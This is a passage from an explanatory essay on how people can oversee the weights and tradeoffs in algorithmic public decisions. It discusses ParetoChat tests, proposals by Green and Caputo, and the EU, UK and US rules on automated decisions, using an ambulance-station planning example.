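The proposal's main attraction is that it saves attention. People who approve thousands of requests tend to stop reading them, so a system that sent them only the disputed cases might get better judgments. Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one set of weights, and presents it as an untested concept.

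Once the program has flagged a choice, it could pick at random instead of waiting for a person. This is quick, uses few resources and is perhaps fairer. But Wang notes that a random choice doesn't follow from the agent's own aims, which weakens the case for holding the agent accountable.

### Exploring options in conversation

Interactive tools address another problem, that people may not know what they want until they see what is possible. A manager using ParetoChat can ask in ordinary language for a balanced solution, object that it costs too much, and ask for something between two earlier answers. A language model turns each request into weights, priorities or limits, and a conventional optimisation program uses them to find a solution. The manager can check and correct the model's interpretation of the request.

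Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a language model in place of human decision-makers. The model scored each solution using a hidden formula. The test problems included choosing items to fit within a capacity limit when each item contributed to several aims. On the version with three aims and a weighted-sum scoring formula, the model looked at about 6 solutions per run with ParetoChat, compared with about 18 with each of two established methods. With ParetoChat, it found the best available solution in only 1 of 30 runs, compared with 7 for one established method and none for the other.

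More searching helped. When Ceyhan required the stand-in to complete at least 15 rounds, it looked at about 11 solutions and found the best one in 9 of 30 runs. The average shortfall fell from 4.2% to 1.7% of the gap between the best and worst efficient solutions. A busy manager might reasonably accept the larger shortfall to save time.

The scoring formula never changed in these tests, so they measure how well the tool finds what a user already values, not whether the conversation changes those values. Ceyhan cites earlier experiments in which people learned their preferences as they went, made mistakes, and sometimes stopped because they were tired. Their final choice could also depend on where they started. If ParetoChat answers a first request for "balance" with equal weights, that solution may influence every later request.

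The courier trial on historical data also showed that the tool could misinterpret a user's request. In a snapshot with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay. Each time, the tool used a weighted sum, which kept some weight on the other aims. It used a strict priority only when the user named that method. The error made little difference here, because delivery delay had already fallen to 285 minutes and the strict priority didn't reduce it further. But a user who didn't know the method's name might have assumed that the tool had followed the request.

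In the ambulance example, a board member could reach plan B by setting a limit on rural waits, but someone who asked for a plan "between A and C" might miss it. If the tool applied a weighted sum within limits that allowed both A and C, it would again choose one of those two. A board would also need a way to find aims that the tool's designers left out and support for making decisions as a group, and the current version has neither.

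Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a related design pattern, "branch and compare goals". They argue that people need to understand the alternatives to form preferences and decide together, even if they are no longer needed to catch the software's mistakes. This is a reason to build exploratory tools even if people are poor reviewers. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their approach with two hypothetical cases, one about public investment, but say the cases don't establish that it works.

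### Public approval before use

Existing policies usually let an agency use an algorithm if a person oversees it. Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and then win approval from the public or an elected body. The aim is to hold agency leaders responsible for choosing the system, so that they can't shift the blame to its operators.

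The agency would start by writing a report. In it, the agency would check whether the law should prohibit the proposed use outright, as some campaigners say of police face recognition. If not, it would consider how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that job. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In cases between these two, people should decide, and the agency should add an algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

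Choosing ambulance stations means balancing conflicting goals, so by this test the board should decide even if the forecasts are excellent. The planning software could still assist if there were evidence that boards decide better with it. But Green usually measures improvement by accuracy and fairness, which don't show whether a board has chosen the right tradeoff between rural and average response times.

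The report would also need evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Green suggests quick experiments with ordinary people, then tests with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring once the system is in use. None of the policies in Green's survey called for such tests before deployment.

For the approval stage, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 departments have had to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they had responded. Either process lets outsiders object before an agency depends on the system, but both take time and staff, and organised groups may dominate the meeting. Green offers no trial comparing agencies that follow the full procedure with those that don't.

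The procedure would require access to the source code, training data and development process, but it would not specifically require a vote on the weights. A council could approve a planning program without noticing that a weight of 0.55 determined where the stations went. To prevent that, the report would have to give the exchange rate in ordinary units and show which plans rank first at other rates.

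### Dossiers, change triggers and audits

Approving software at the start doesn't help much if it changes a month later. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system that an American agency relies on for rules or individual decisions. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons that courts use to review an agency's action.

The dossier would describe the system's purpose, data, performance for different groups, known failures and changes over time. It would list the officials responsible and any vendor restrictions on disclosure. It would record whether staff can depart from the system's advice and whether they do in practice, which is more informative than a statement that a person makes the final decision. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a much longer dossier than one that sorts the post.

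The second part of the proposal covers software updates. If an update significantly changes what a system does, it may amount to changing the rule the system applies, and Caputo thinks it should then go through the process required for a rule change. Small adjustments would be exempt, because repeating the whole process for each one would stop agencies from improving their software.

The size of an adjustment does not reliably predict whether it will change the decision. Lowering the ambulance service's weight on mean response from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves plan A in first place, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 moves the stations. Adding plan D can reverse the result even if no weight changes. A useful trigger would therefore compare the system's decisions before and after an update, including updates to its data and list of options.

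Under the third part, "deference to audit", judges would give weight to an agency's decision if the agency had tested its system against set standards. The judges would check that the agency had carried out a proper audit, and technical experts would check the system itself. Caputo expects this to reduce the cost of oversight, because one audit can cover thousands of decisions.

An auditor can confirm that a program applies a weight of 0.55 correctly, but not that 0.55 is the right weight. A court that defers to an audit could even protect a bad value judgment if it treated a technically sound system as a justified policy. Caputo partly addresses this by proposing AI tools that would show legislators how an agency's conclusion would change under other assumptions, such as a different value for a statistical life.

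An agency could design those tools to favour its own proposal by emphasising the proposal's benefits and presenting the alternatives badly. Caputo would require the agency to include credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and would have independent reviewers check samples of the output. Few other proposals address control over which options are presented as well as control over the final decision. The framework draws on existing guidance and technical practice, but it is still a proposal, and its benefits depend on courts and legislators having the will and expertise to use it.

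### What the European Union requires

Existing laws give people some information about automated decisions, but they rarely give anyone power over the weights.

| Rule | What it discloses about the system's aims or weights | Who must approve the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Providers document what the system optimises and how its parameters matter, mainly for regulators | No public body, in most cases |
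| EU data protection regulation | People affected can get an explanation of how the system used their data | Nobody |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People affected get information about significant automated decisions | Nobody |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies assess a high-impact system's purpose and effects | Nobody specifically, though an official must accept the risk |

The EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The law also expects them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training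 and authority.

These requirements address some of the complaints about token reviewers, but they depend heavily on awareness and training. Green cites research in which training reduced some effects of automation bias but did not eliminate it. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently caught 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the pair would catch about 25%. The tasks are very different, but the example shows that a second reviewer may add less protection than the rule suggests.

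The Act's technical documentation rules do more to reveal preferences. A provider must record what a system is designed to optimise, the relevance of its different parameters, and some of the tradeoffs made in complying with the law. Regulators can demand this file, but the public has no general right to see it. Many public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. This assessment resembles the first stage of Green's proposal, but there is no public vote.

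The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The amendment did not change the human oversight obligations for these uses. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline updated in October 2026, says that the whole Act will be in effect in 2028. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI started in August 2026, but it doesn't require telling them how a system trades one aim against another.

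Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want stronger public control could agree that the delay solved little and still want the opposite reform.

Annex III includes software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, but not software that plans where to put the stations. The Act would therefore require a trained person to oversee the dispatch software, even though there may be ten seconds to decide. Because the law focuses on particular high-risk uses, it leaves out station planning, the decision people are best placed to make, since a board has months to consider it.

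### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing. A company could try to avoid the restriction by supplying a score and leaving the final decision to someone else. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited that strategy in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a lender's refusal of a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

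The court considered who effectively made the decision, not just who had the formal authority to make it. The bank had the right to grant the loan, but a low score led it to refuse in almost all cases. Without this interpretation, applicants could have been left without legal protection, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided. It remains unclear how much a decision-maker must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Virginia judges, for example, followed fewer than half of the recommendations to divert offenders from prison, and it is hard to say whether a court would find that they drew strongly on the scores.

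In 2025, the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It said she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might help to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her rights.

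This kind of explanation can reveal part of a preference function. If an applicant learns that another 200 euros of monthly income would have made up for one missed payment, she knows the rate at which the system traded income against missed payments in her case. She can challenge the result, but she has no right to help set the rate, and other applicants may never learn what it is.

### Britain's test and America's memorandum

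Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can make further rules on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already set standards for reviewers in its guidance on the earlier law. Reviewers should take an active part, weigh the system's recommendation along with other relevant factors, and have the competence and authority to reject it. Someone who approves every refusal that appears on her screen would not meet these standards, even if her employer called her the decision-maker.

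A decision that fails the test is often still lawful. The 2025 Act relaxed the earlier restrictions, and except in cases that involve especially sensitive data, organisations can make many significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This may be more honest than requiring a human reviewer who doesn't actually review the decisions. But because the safeguards start with an individual complaint, they are a poor way to discover that a weight in the software disadvantages a whole district.

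In the United States, federal agencies follow M-25-21, a White House memorandum of April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Caputo reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact.

For these systems, agencies must test the software before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have a way to appeal, and agencies should seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. Senior officials can sometimes waive requirements. These duties cover more of a system's life than a rule requiring a person to approve each output, but an agency can meet them without publishing the system's weights or seeking outside approval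 for those weights.

A memorandum is also easier to replace than a statute. M-25-21 replaced guidance from the Biden administration. Mulligan, who had worked on AI policy in that White House, and Bamberger praise that administration's approach for examining the values in AI systems and involving the public throughout the systems' use. Caputo wants to write the dossier into administrative law so that people could challenge an inadequate one in court.

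None of the rules in the table would settle who chooses between ambulance plans A and C. The data protection laws concern decisions about individuals, the American memorandum covers federal agencies, and the AI Act's list covers dispatch but not plans like these. A county that wants its board to approve the rural weight would have to write that requirement into its own rules or its contract with the vendor.
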